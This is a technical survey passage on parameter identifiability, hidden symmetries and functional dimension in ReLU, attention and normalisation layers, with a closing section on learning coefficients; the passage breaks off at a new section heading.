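In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every fold is flat, and for almost every parameter the folds determine the weights up to permutation and rescaling. With two or more hidden layers, the folds of deeper units bend. These bends help determine the weights, but later layers can erase the folds of earlier ones. Deep ReLU networks can therefore have hidden symmetries, which are redundancies beyond permutation and positive rescaling, and these occur on sets of parameters with positive volume.

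### Bent hyperplanes

Suppose a network has inputs x and y, its first hidden layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(y), and a unit in its second layer computes ReLU(z), where z = u₁ + 2u₂ − 2. The unit's fold is the set of inputs where z = 0. The formula for z in terms of x and y depends on which first-layer units are active.

| Region | Formula for z | Where z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x > 0, y > 0 | x + 2y − 2 | The segment from (2, 0) to (0, 1) |
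| x > 0, y ≤ 0 | x − 2 | A vertical ray down from (2, 0) |
| x ≤ 0, y > 0 | 2y − 2 | A horizontal ray left from (0, 1) |
| x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | −2 | Nowhere |

The three pieces form one line with two corners, each on the fold of a first-layer unit. With more inputs, the pieces are parts of hyperplanes, and the whole fold is a bent hyperplane.

A fold can bend only where it crosses the fold of a unit in an earlier layer, because elsewhere a single affine formula describes z. Assuming that the network's affine formula changes whenever a unit switches on or off (the "linear regions assumption"), Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that in almost every network, folds do bend at every such crossing. So when two folds cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper unit, and if neither bends, the two units are in the same layer.

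### Recovering the weights from the bends

The size of a bend gives the weight between two units. In the example, suppose that other second-layer units keep the first-layer folds visible, and that an observer can see all the folds but not the weights. Each piece of the bent fold is perpendicular to the gradient of z there, so it shows the gradient's direction but not its length.

Rescaling allows the observer to set the gradient below the line y = 0 to (1, 0). Above that line it must be c(1, 2) for some positive c. Only u₂ switches on at y = 0, so the difference between the two gradients,

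c(1, 2) − (1, 0) = (c − 1, 2c),

must be a multiple of (0, 1). Hence c = 1, and the weight from u₂ is 2. The bend at x = 0 gives a weight of 1 from u₁ in the same way, and the position of the fold gives the bias, −2.

The bends also show which side of its fold a first-layer unit is active on. If the second unit computed ReLU(−y) instead of ReLU(y), only u₁ would be active where x and y are both positive. The bent fold would then be vertical there, but it is slanted.

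Rolnick and Körding turned this into an algorithm that needs only the network's outputs at inputs of its choice:

1. Follow long random lines through input space and find the points where the slope of the output changes.
2. Find more kinks around each of these points and fit a hyperplane to them.
3. Look for kinks far away on the same hyperplane. If they are there, the hyperplane is the fold of a first-layer unit. If not, the fold bends and belongs to a deeper unit.
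4. Follow each remaining fold across the folds already identified, and compute the weights from its bends. Repeat this for each layer.

They tested the method on untrained networks, on networks trained to classify handwritten digits, and on networks trained to memorise 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer to high precision in networks with two or more layers, and the number of queries grew linearly with the width of that layer. In two-layer networks it also recovered the second layer, except for a small fraction of the weights. The method fails if noise is added to the outputs.

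The missing weights belong to pairs of units whose folds never cross. If one unit is always inactive when the other is active, small changes to the weight between them don't change the function, so no method could recover it. In other cases the function may still determine the weight, but the algorithm can't recover it because there is no bend to measure. The last hidden layer needs separate treatment because there are no deeper folds to indicate which side of each fold is active. Grillo and Montúfar show that this leaves no ambiguity for generic parameters that otherwise meet the algorithm's conditions.

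Special weights can make even the order of the layers ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar give the function

f(x, y) = min(0, max(y − x + 1, −y)),

which has kinks along three rays from the point (1, 0). One network that computes it has the first layer u₁ = ReLU(x), u₂ = ReLU(y) and the output

ReLU(u₁ − 2u₂ − 1) − ReLU(u₁ − u₂ − 1).

Another has the first layer v₁ = ReLU(x + y), v₂ = ReLU(x − y − 1) and the output

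ReLU(½v₁ − 3⁄2·v₂ − ½) − ReLU(½v₁ − ½v₂ − ½).

At (3, 1), for example, both networks output −1. The ray along y = 0 comes from the first layer in one network and from the second layer in the other. This cannot happen for generic parameters, because the kinks around a bend always show which fold belongs to the earlier layer.

### Which architectures have identifiable parameters

Rolnick and Körding's theorem leaves open which architectures have parameters that meet its conditions. Grillo and Montúfar point out that it also proves uniqueness only among parameters that meet those conditions. A network that violates them might still compute the same function as one that meets them. Uniqueness among all generic parameters is a stronger property, and identifiability, which allows no exceptions, is stronger still.

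Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, studied architectures whose widths never increase from one layer to the next. They proved that if the input and all hidden layers have width at least two, some open set of parameters is identifiable among generic parameters.

Grigsby and colleagues studied architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. They build the network one layer at a time, so that each new fold crosses every fold of the previous layer, and then apply Rolnick and Körding's theorem. Grillo and Montúfar found a gap in this argument. Every unit in a later layer can be inactive around one of the crossings, which makes the output constant there, so the crossing cannot be detected from the output. They show this for a network with two inputs followed by three layers of two units each.

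For networks with non-increasing widths, *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions on the parameters under which two networks that compute the same function must have the same weights, up to permutation and rescaling. Its examples include networks that Phuong and Lampert's theorem does not cover. Neither paper's width condition allows, for example, three inputs followed by hidden layers of four, two and two units.

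Grillo and Montúfar's theorem covers every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. Each of these architectures has an open set of parameters that are identifiable among all parameters. The proof has three parts:

- **Construction.** Within a bounded region, the folds of each layer are nearly parallel and do not cross one another, while the folds of the next layer run across all of them. At least one unit in each layer is active at every input in the region, so no layer erases the folds before it. Small changes to the weights preserve this arrangement, which therefore holds on an open set.
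- **Comparison with generic parameters.** The kinks of the function show that the arrangement is present, so any other generic parameter with the same function must have it too. Rolnick and Körding's method then recovers the same weights from both.
- **Exclusion of special parameters.** Non-generic parameters form a set of lower dimension, and so do the functions they compute. These functions cannot fill the whole set of functions from the construction, and removing them leaves an open set of identifiable parameters.

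The same analysis shows that every such architecture has an open set of parameters for which the network computes a function that no shallower network with generic weights can compute, however wide it is.

Layers with a single unit remain an open problem. Such a layer passes only one number forward, so the folds of all later units occur where this number takes particular values. Folds at different values never cross, so there are no bends to compare. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable parameters.

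### Functional dimension

The functional dimension of a parameter is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights and biases can alter the function. For any finite set of inputs, the derivatives of the outputs at those inputs with respect to every weight and bias form a matrix. The functional dimension is the largest rank of this matrix over all finite sets of inputs. The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest value over all its parameters.

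Near an identifiable parameter, rescaling is the only continuous redundancy, and each hidden unit contributes one direction. Grillo and Montúfar's theorem therefore implies that, for every architecture it covers,

functional dimension = number of weights and biases − number of hidden units.

A network with widths 2-3-1 has 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 weights and biases in its hidden layer and 3 + 1 = 4 in its output layer, for a total of 13. Subtracting one for each of the three hidden units gives a functional dimension of 10. Adding a second hidden layer of three units raises the parameter count to 25 and the functional dimension to 19.

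These are maximum values. In deep ReLU networks, whole regions of parameter space can have a lower functional dimension.

### Four sources of hidden symmetry

Grigsby and colleagues describe four mechanisms that create hidden symmetries. Small examples are enough to show each of them.

A unit can be inactive for every input. For example, the outputs u₁ and u₂ of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(−u₁ − 2u₂ − 1) always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's function, and small changes to its incoming weights and bias have no effect either.

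Some ReLU networks have two units in consecutive layers that are never active together. For example, let u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(−x), and let a unit in the next layer compute ReLU(u₂ − 3u₁ − 1). This unit is active only for x < −1, where u₁ is zero, so replacing −3 with any other negative weight gives the same function.

A later layer can erase kinks created by an earlier layer. If u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(x − 1), then ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 3) equals 2 ReLU(x − 2), so the kinks at 0 and 1 do not appear in the output. Changing the first layer to ReLU(x + 0.5) and ReLU(x − 1.5) moves both kinks but leaves the output unchanged, because u₁ + u₂ stays the same wherever the second layer is active.

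Finally, the outputs of a layer may lie on a line or plane wherever the next unit is active. Let u₁ = ReLU(x) and u₂ = ReLU(x + 1), and suppose the next unit computes ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 3). This unit is active only when x > 1, where u₂ = u₁ + 1. The unit ReLU(1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ − 2.5) computes the same function of x, because the expressions inside the two ReLUs differ by a multiple of u₁ − u₂ + 1, which is zero when x > 1.

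### How often random networks have full functional dimension

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common continuous hidden symmetries are at the start of training. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 random parameter settings, computed the gradient of the single output at many random inputs, and found the rank of these gradients. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum functional dimension, for architectures whose input and hidden layers all have the same width.

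| Width | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Deeper networks reached full functional dimension much less often. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that activity varies more in deep networks, so units are more likely to be inactive everywhere or to erase earlier folds. Greater width helped only when the number of inputs grew with it. With five inputs throughout, wider hidden layers made full functional dimension slightly less common. More inputs plausibly help because two folds are more likely to cross in a higher-dimensional space.

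The rank at sampled inputs can be lower than the true functional dimension, so the percentages are lower bounds. However, full functional dimension rules out only continuous hidden symmetries, so two separate parameter settings could still compute the same function.

In architectures where full functional dimension was common, the distribution of functional dimension had several peaks, spaced by about the width of the network. Grigsby and colleagues note that a permanently inactive unit should lower the dimension by twice the width, and they do not explain the spacing. Their count assumes that a unit has as many outgoing weights as incoming ones. In the last hidden layer of a single-output network, each unit has only one outgoing weight, so an inactive unit lowers the dimension by the width plus one. Inactive units in that layer may therefore account for some of the peaks.

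### Minimal networks that are not identifiable

For one hidden tanh layer, Sussmann's theorem implies that every minimal parameter is identifiable. Only the converse is true in ReLU networks, where every identifiable parameter is minimal. This is because a function that needs fewer units than the network has can also be represented with some unit's weights all set to zero, and that unit's incoming weights can vary freely without changing the function.

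Grillo and Montúfar prove that minimal parameters can fail to be identifiable on an open set. Their theorem applies to architectures with at least two hidden layers, where every layer has at least two units and the last hidden layer has at least four. Identifiability fails because some units are always active.

Suppose that the last hidden layer contains the units

p = ReLU(u₁ + 2u₂ + 1) and q = ReLU(2u₁ + u₂ + 1).

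Since u₁ and u₂ are never negative, both units are always active and compute affine functions. Let p contribute to the first output and q to the second, each with weight 1. We can replace p by

p′ = ReLU(2u₁ + 2.5u₂ + 1.5) = p + ½q

and recover the first output's old contribution as p′ − ½q. The function stays the same, but p′ is not a rescaled copy of p. Mixing two always-active units in this way gives at least two continuous directions of redundancy beyond rescaling.

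An always-active ReLU unit leaves no fold in the function, so the function determines only the combined effect of such units. Tanh units cannot create this redundancy, because tanh is not affine on any interval. Two always-active units may both be necessary. For one hidden layer, Grillo and Montúfar show that each visible fold needs its own unit, and that a linear part with two independent outputs generally needs two more.

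### A complete description for two hidden layers

Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the symmetries of generic ReLU networks with two hidden layers, provided that the first hidden layer has at least two units and no more units than there are inputs. They call these three-layer bottleneck networks, counting the output layer as the third. The restriction on width ensures that the outputs of the first layer can take every combination of non-negative values. The signs of the second layer's weights and biases then decide whether a generic parameter is identifiable. It fails to be identifiable exactly when at least one of the following holds:

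- some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is never active;
- some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always active;
- one first-layer unit has positive weights to every second-layer unit, and all other second-layer weights and biases are negative.

In the last case, the second layer hides a fold. Suppose that the second layer computes

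ReLU(2u₁ − u₂ − 4) and ReLU(u₁ − 3u₂ − 1).

Both second-layer units are inactive around the fold of u₁, so that fold does not appear in the function. Raising the bias of u₁ by 1 moves the fold, and lowering the second layer's biases from −4 and −1 to −6 and −2 restores the function. The bias of u₁ can rise without limit in this way, but it can fall by at most 1, because beyond that point the fold would appear in the function.

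If the second layer has only one unit, a discrete symmetry also appears. Let p and q be the inputs to the two first-layer ReLUs. Then

ReLU(ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(p − q) − ReLU(−q) − 1).

For instance, both sides equal 4 at p = 5 and q = −2. The identity replaces p with p − q and reverses the second unit, without changing any other weight. In a network with one hidden layer, by contrast, orientation reversal requires the slopes of the reversed units to cancel.

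The classification makes it possible to calculate how common identifiable parameters are. If every sign is equally likely and the hidden layers have widths n₁ and n₂, the share of identifiable parameters is

(1 − 2^(−n₁))^(n₂) − n₁ · 2^(−(n₁+1)n₂).

This is about 53% for two hidden layers of two units, 85% for two layers of five and 99% for two layers of ten. In Grigsby and colleagues' experiment, only 25% of the networks with three hidden layers of five units had full functional dimension. The 85% and 25% figures measure different properties, but the large gap suggests that a third hidden layer adds many new ways for redundancy to arise.

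The description also gives a polynomial-time test of whether two generic bottleneck networks compute the same function. The test removes inactive units, then uses the signs to check for a hidden fold. If there is none, the first layers must match up to permutation and rescaling, and the test compares the remaining layers using their folds, kinks and one affine formula. If there is a hidden fold, the test matches the other folds and solves for the single number by which the hidden one has moved. When the second layer has only one unit, the orientations of the matched folds show which units to reverse, so the test doesn't need to try every combination.

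Gegenfurtner and colleagues do not expect such a simple description when the first layer has more units than inputs. The layer's outputs then no longer fill the whole non-negative region, and the number of activation patterns to consider may grow exponentially.

### Identifiable pairs of layers in a redundant network

A deeper network can be redundant even if every two consecutive hidden layers form an identifiable network. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct such networks with three hidden layers. One unit per layer is enough to illustrate the mechanism:

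u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(1 − u), r = ReLU(5 − v).

In the full network, u is never negative, so v lies between 0 and 1 and the third unit is always active. Raising its bias from 5 to 6 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer's bias falls by that unit's outgoing weight.

Taken alone, the second and third layers can receive any real number u as input. When u < −4, v is greater than 5 and the third unit switches off. The resulting fold fixes the third unit's bias. The redundancy therefore appears only when the first layer restricts the inputs to the second. For networks with polynomial activation functions, by contrast, Usevich and colleagues showed in 2025 that checking consecutive pairs of layers can be enough to establish identifiability.

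## Symmetries of linear, normalisation and attention layers

Swapping tanh or ReLU units, flipping the signs of tanh units, or rescaling ReLU units by positive factors can leave a network's function unchanged if the adjacent weights are adjusted to match. Mixing the units generally cannot, because the activation function acts on each unit separately. When two linear maps have no activation function between them, any invertible linear mixing of the intermediate units preserves their product, provided the second map undoes the mixing. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, contain many such pairs.

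### Two linear maps in a row

Let A be an r × n matrix and B an m × r matrix, so that BA maps n inputs to m outputs through r intermediate units. For any invertible r × r matrix G,

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A).

*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives a small example. With semicolons between rows, let B = [½, ¼; 1, ½] and A = [2, 4; 4, 8], and let G be diagonal with entries 2 and 4. The new factors are BG = [1, 1; 2, 2] and G⁻¹A = [1, 2; 1, 2]. Both pairs multiply to [2, 4; 4, 8], but the new pair is easier to compress because it contains only two distinct values.

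Suppose that BA = B′A′ has rank r. The columns of B and B′ then span the same r-dimensional space, so B′ = BG for exactly one invertible G, and therefore A′ = G⁻¹A. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, use this lemma to count dimensions. G has r² entries, so r² of the r(m + n) dimensions are redundant. Without the rank condition, such a G may not exist. In the example, the product has rank 1 although r = 2, and it can also be factored as the identity matrix times [2, 4; 4, 8]. Since B has rank 1, no invertible G turns it into the identity.

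A common way to fine-tune a large model is to freeze a weight matrix W and train only a low-rank adapter, a product BA of rank at most r that is added to W. The function depends on the adapter only through BA, so replacing B with BG⁻¹ and A with GA, for any invertible r × r matrix G, leaves the function unchanged. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights and r² = 64 redundant dimensions. Training usually starts with B = 0, where the redundancy is much larger because A can take any value. If r = 1, the adapters that leave W unchanged form two linear subspaces, A = 0 and B = 0, which cross at the origin like the two lines of ab = 0. This structure also matters for the learning coefficient of linear networks.

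### Scaling the weights before a normalisation layer

Batch normalisation standardises the input z = b·x + c of each unit over a batch of examples:

(z − mean(z)) / √(var(z) + ε).

The small constant ε, often 10⁻⁵, prevents division by zero. If ε were zero, multiplying b and c by any positive t would scale the numerator and denominator equally, leaving the output unchanged. Zhao and colleagues list this symmetry, using a formula without ε. The bias c is redundant whatever the value of ε, because subtracting the mean removes it.

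With ε included, scaling the weights is only an approximate symmetry. If z has variance v, the standardised values have standard deviation √(v/(v + ε)). For v = 1 this is 0.999995, and multiplying the weights by 10 barely changes it. Multiplying them by 0.01 reduces v to 0.0001 and the standard deviation to 0.953. A learned gain after the normalisation cannot undo this change exactly, because v differs from batch to batch.

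If ε were zero, weight decay could shrink the weights indefinitely without changing the function. In practice ε is positive, so the function starts to change once v is comparable to ε.

Layer normalisation standardises across the units of a layer, separately for each example, so multiplying every unit's incoming weights by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. Adding the same vector to every unit's incoming weights also has no effect, because it only shifts the mean. Root-mean-square normalisation (RMSNorm) divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it has only the scaling symmetry.

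### Changes of basis inside an attention head

A transformer represents each token, such as a word or part of a word, by a vector of D numbers. An attention head lets each token collect information from the others. For tokens x and y it computes a query Qx and a key Ky, whose inner product is, up to a fixed factor, the score

(Qx)ᵀ(Ky) = xᵀQᵀKy.

For each x, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors Vy and multiplies the average by an output matrix O. In a head of width r, the matrices Q, K and V are r × D and O is D × r.

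The function depends on these matrices only through the products QᵀK and OV. For any invertible r × r matrices G and H, it therefore survives the changes

Q → GQ, K → (G⁻¹)ᵀK, V → HV, O → OH⁻¹.

H passes through the attention step because averaging is linear. A head of width 64 has 64² + 64² = 8,192 free dimensions. With D = 768 and 12 such heads, a layer has 2,359,296 weights and 98,304 free dimensions, about 4% of the number of weights. The order of the heads is also arbitrary because the layer adds up their outputs, which gives 12! = 479,001,600 permutations.

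Biases add a little more freedom to the parameters. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that query and key biases transform along with Q and K, and notes that adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. A key bias adds the same amount to every score of a given query token, so its 64 entries are free. Because the attention weights add up to 1, a value bias contributes a constant that the layer's output bias can absorb, which frees another 64 dimensions.

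In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so all heads in a group must use the same change of basis. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points this out for rescalings, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) does so for value–output rotations. A layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups has 8 independent pairs (G, H) instead of 32.

### How rotary encoding shrinks the query–key group

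Attention in this form ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers encode position separately. Sinusoidal encoding adds a position-dependent vector to each token. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this leaves the symmetries unchanged, because it shifts the inputs reversibly.

Rotary encoding splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates. It rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different frequency for each pair. If R(τ) is the combined rotation for two tokens at distance τ, the score becomes xᵀQᵀR(τ)Ky. A change of basis must now satisfy

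GᵀR(τ)(G⁻¹)ᵀ = R(τ) for every τ,

which means that Gᵀ commutes with all the rotations. Treat each pair of coordinates as one complex number, so that R(τ) multiplies it by e^(iτθ), where θ is the pair's frequency. G cannot mix pairs with different frequencies, and within a pair it can only rotate and rescale, which amounts to multiplying by a non-zero complex number. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same group.

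A head of width 64 has 32 pairs, so the query–key group shrinks from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The value–output group keeps its 4,096 dimensions, for a total of 4,160. Key biases can no longer be changed freely, because their contribution to the score now depends on τ.

Rotary attention has more independent directions than ordinary attention for the same number of weights, but it cannot represent every function that ordinary attention can. A rotary head cannot produce a non-zero score that is the same at every distance, because R(τ) averages to zero over many distances. The dimension count alone is therefore weak evidence of a practical advantage, although Tran, Bui and colleagues conclude that rotary attention can represent a strictly larger class of functions and see this as a reason for its popularity.

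### How far attention determines its weights

In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved that, for generic weights, head permutations and changes of basis are the only symmetries of a single attention layer without positional encoding. They assume that r is at most D, that QᵀK and OV have rank r in every head, and that no two heads of a layer have the same QᵀK. Under these assumptions, two layers with the same number of heads compute the same function on sequences of every length if and only if these symmetries relate them.

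The proof follows the pattern of Sussmann's theorem, with heads in place of tanh units. It shows that a sum of heads with different matrices QᵀK outputs zero for every sequence only if every OV is zero. The exceptions resemble redundant tanh units. If two heads have the same QᵀK, the layer's output depends only on the sum of their OV matrices, and if a head has OV = 0, its queries and keys do not affect the output.

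Tran, Bui and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for rotary attention, with the smaller query–key group, and used it to align trained transformers.

Stacked layers are harder to analyse. Henry and colleagues studied single-head networks without skip connections, in which the raw scores replace the softmax weights. This "lightning" attention has an extra symmetry, because multiplying a layer's scores by λ and its values by 1/λ leaves its output unchanged. Another symmetry is a change of basis between layers, in which one layer's values are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the next layer's queries, keys and values undo it. For generic weights and at least three tokens, they proved that there are no symmetries beyond these two and the query–key changes of basis, provided that the hidden widths are equal and no larger than the input and output widths.

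The redundancy can be large. If all matrices are D × D, a network with l layers has 3D²l weights but only D²(l + 1) − l independent directions. Henry and colleagues report a ratio of weights to independent directions of 3/2 for deep networks, but their formulas give 3.

Softmax removes the scaling symmetry because the attention weights must add up to 1. Henry and colleagues proved that the function computed by a single softmax layer determines QᵀK and the value matrix, unless that function is zero everywhere. They conjectured that, for generic weights, the two kinds of basis change are the only symmetries of deep softmax networks, and found the predicted dimension in numerical tests with two layers. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still listed the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as an open problem.

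Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proved the conjecture for softmax and other analytic normalisations. The proof uses tokens that differ from their mean by a small amount, about ε. The first layer moves the mean by an amount of order ε² and shrinks the differences to order ε³, so the second layer moves the mean by order ε⁶ and the third by order ε¹⁸. Because these orders differ, the layers can be recovered one at a time.

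Exceptional weights can make the queries and keys of whole layers impossible to identify. For example, if some layer has QᵀK = 0, every token receives the same average, so the queries and keys of all later layers have no effect.

Weights can be very hard to measure even when the network's function determines them. In a three-layer network with D = 4 and heads of width 2, Konda counts 96 weight dimensions, of which 44 are redundant and 52 are identifiable. When the query and key weights were small, a double-precision computation found only 40 of the 52 identifiable dimensions, and a calculation with 120 digits found the other 12.

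Konda's theorem does not cover skip connections, multiple heads or the masks that hide later tokens in language models. The full symmetry group of a deep transformer remains unknown.

### Rotating the residual stream

Skip connections tie the layers' changes of basis together. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, from which all later layers read. A single matrix must therefore serve the whole stream. RMSNorm narrows the choice further, because a matrix that changes a vector's length generally does not pass through it. Rotations and reflections do. If U is one of these, ‖Ux‖ = ‖x‖ and

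RMSNorm(Ux) = U RMSNorm(x).

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) turn this into an exact symmetry in *SliceGPT*. They apply U to the token embeddings and to the output of every layer, and Uᵀ before every matrix that takes the residual stream as input. The stabilising constant doesn't break the symmetry, because U preserves lengths.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which breaks the rotation symmetry because a rotation mixes coordinates with different gains. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrices and setting them to 1 restores the symmetry, which has D(D − 1)/2 dimensions, or 8,386,560 for D = 4,096. If the gains stay where they are, the transformations in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) only reorder coordinates and flip their signs. The gains are also redundant, because multiplying one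 by a nonzero constant and dividing the next layer's weights for that coordinate by the same constant leaves the output unchanged.

Layer normalisation does not allow arbitrary rotations, because subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by building the subtraction into the preceding output matrices, which converts the network to RMSNorm. They then rotate the stream, without changing the network's function, so that some coordinates carry little signal. Deleting those coordinates preserves the function only approximately, but it removed up to 25% of the parameters of the language model Llama-2 70B while preserving 99% of its zero-shot performance.

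### Activations with and without a scaling symmetry

Transformers alternate attention with feed-forward layers, whose symmetries depend on the activation function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) classifies, for several activation functions, the invertible matrices that can be applied before the activation with the same effect as applying some invertible matrix after it. The classification matches the permutations and rescalings of ReLU units described earlier, but omits the logistic sign flip because it also changes a bias.

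Many transformers use GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that the matrices for GELU are also products of a permutation and a diagonal matrix. The diagonal matrix must be the identity. Near zero, GELU(z) ≈ 0.5z + 0.4z², so replacing z by tz multiplies the linear term by t and the quadratic term by t², and these factors are equal only for t = 1. GELU does share one redundancy with ReLU. Since GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, flipping the sign of a unit's input changes its output by a linear term, so a group of units can be flipped together if these terms cancel.

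Gated layers multiply two branches together. Each hidden unit computes

a σ(g·x)(u·x),

with gate weights g, value weights u and outgoing weight a. Multiplying u by any non-zero t and dividing a by t leaves the unit unchanged, whatever σ is, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows. SwiGLU, which uses σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and GeGLU, which uses GELU, therefore both have this scaling symmetry. Their gate weights have none, a point that *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) makes for SwiGLU. ReGLU uses ReLU as σ, so its gate weights can also scale by a positive factor. Hidden units in all these layers can be in any order, provided that their gate and value weights move together, as *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) notes.

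### Table of symmetries

The dimensions below are for generic weights and leave out biases.

| Component | Symmetry | Type | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear maps with r units between them, or a rank-r adapter | Invertible change of basis | Continuous | r² |
| Batch normalisation of h units, if ε = 0 | Positive scale for each unit | Continuous | h |
| RMSNorm directly after a linear layer, if ε = 0 | One common positive scale | Continuous | 1 |
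| Queries and keys, head of width 64 | Invertible change of basis | Continuous | 4,096 |
| The same with rotary encoding | One complex factor for each pair of coordinates | Continuous | 64 |
| Values and outputs, head of width 64 | Invertible change of basis | Continuous | 4,096 |
| Heads of one attention layer | Permutation | Discrete | 0 |
| Residual stream of width D, RMSNorm with gains of 1 | Rotation or reflection | Continuous, with a discrete reflection | D(D − 1)/2 |
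| GELU layer without a gate | Permutation of units | Discrete | 0 |
| SwiGLU or GeGLU layer with h units | Non-zero scale for each unit's value weights | Continuous, with discrete sign flips | h |
| ReGLU layer with h units | The same, and a positive scale for each unit's gate weights | Continuous, with discrete sign flips | 2h |

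## Which redundancies lower the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly good parameters become scarce as the standard for "good" tightens. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters with K(w) < ε, within a bounded region and weighted by the prior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines λ and its companion, the multiplicity m, by the behaviour of this volume as ε goes to zero:

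V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

In a regular model with d parameters, the set is a small ellipsoid whose axes are all proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. With four parameters, λ = 2, and dividing ε by 100 divides the volume by 10,000. If λ were 5/4, the same change in ε would divide the volume by only about 316.

Bayesian statistics needs this volume because it averages over parameters. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the data after averaging over the prior. With n examples, a parameter's contribution to the average shrinks roughly like exp(−nK(w)), so mainly parameters with K below about 1/n count. Their volume is about n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula,

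F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where L is the average loss at an optimal parameter. For a million examples, each unit of λ costs 13.8, and each extra unit of m gives back 2.6. The expected error of Bayesian prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about λ/n.

Different points of W₀ can have different local values of λ. The smallest is the value for the whole model, because the neighbourhoods of the points with that value hold most of the volume when ε is small.

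### The rule for monomials

The volume is easy to find when K is a product of powers. Suppose that K = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) and that the volume element is u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d) du₁ ⋯ du_d. With one variable, K < ε means u < ε^(1/2k), and integrating u^h up to that point gives a multiple of ε^((h+1)/2k). With several variables, each one that appears in K offers a candidate

(hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ).

The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of variables that attain it.

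Most functions K are not monomials, but a change of variables can make them so. For K = x² + y², put x = u and y = uv. Then K = u²(1 + v²), and dx dy becomes u du dv. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. Hence k = 1, h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the expected value for a regular model with two parameters. Geometers call this substitution a blow-up. Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable changes of variables exist for every analytic function, a result known as resolution of singularities. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that λ is therefore always a rational number.

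The theorem guarantees that the substitutions exist, but finding them for a given network can be very hard. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) proves a rule that often shortens the work. If K is a sum of terms that share no variables, their values of λ add up, and so do their values of m − 1. An ordinary squared term therefore contributes ½ to λ, and only the other terms need resolving.

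### Finite and continuous symmetries

Exchanges and sign flips do not change λ. If W₀ consists of N copies of one point, V(ε) is N times the volume around that point, so N only multiplies the constant C. A network with ten tanh units has about 3.7 billion copies of each typical parameter. Compared with a single copy, these lower the free energy by log N ≈ 22, however large n is.

A continuous symmetry lowers λ by ½ for each of its dimensions. Near a typical parameter, K does not depend on the g coordinates that the symmetry moves. If K has a positive definite Hessian in the remaining d − g coordinates, then λ = (d − g)/2 and m = 1.

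The ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and biases and three rescaling directions. At an identifiable parameter with inputs on both sides of every fold, the functional dimension is therefore 10, and λ is half of that, 5, instead of 6.5. K is not analytic for this network, but near such a parameter it lies between two multiples of the squared distance in the ten remaining coordinates, which determines the exponent λ.

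Fixing the scale of each unit would remove the same three parameters without changing λ. Rescaling therefore inflates the parameter count but gives the network no statistical advantage over one written without the redundancy.

Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves the corresponding formula for networks with polynomial activation functions. The formula requires that, at every optimal parameter, the function has zero derivative only in the symmetry directions. It covers Graziani's earlier example with squared activations, in which unrelated parameters compute the same function. That network has 12 weights and four rescaling directions, and λ = 4 with m = 1. The function is a singular point of the set of computable functions, but λ has the same value there as at a typical function because it depends only on the behavior near each parameter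 separately.

### Crossings

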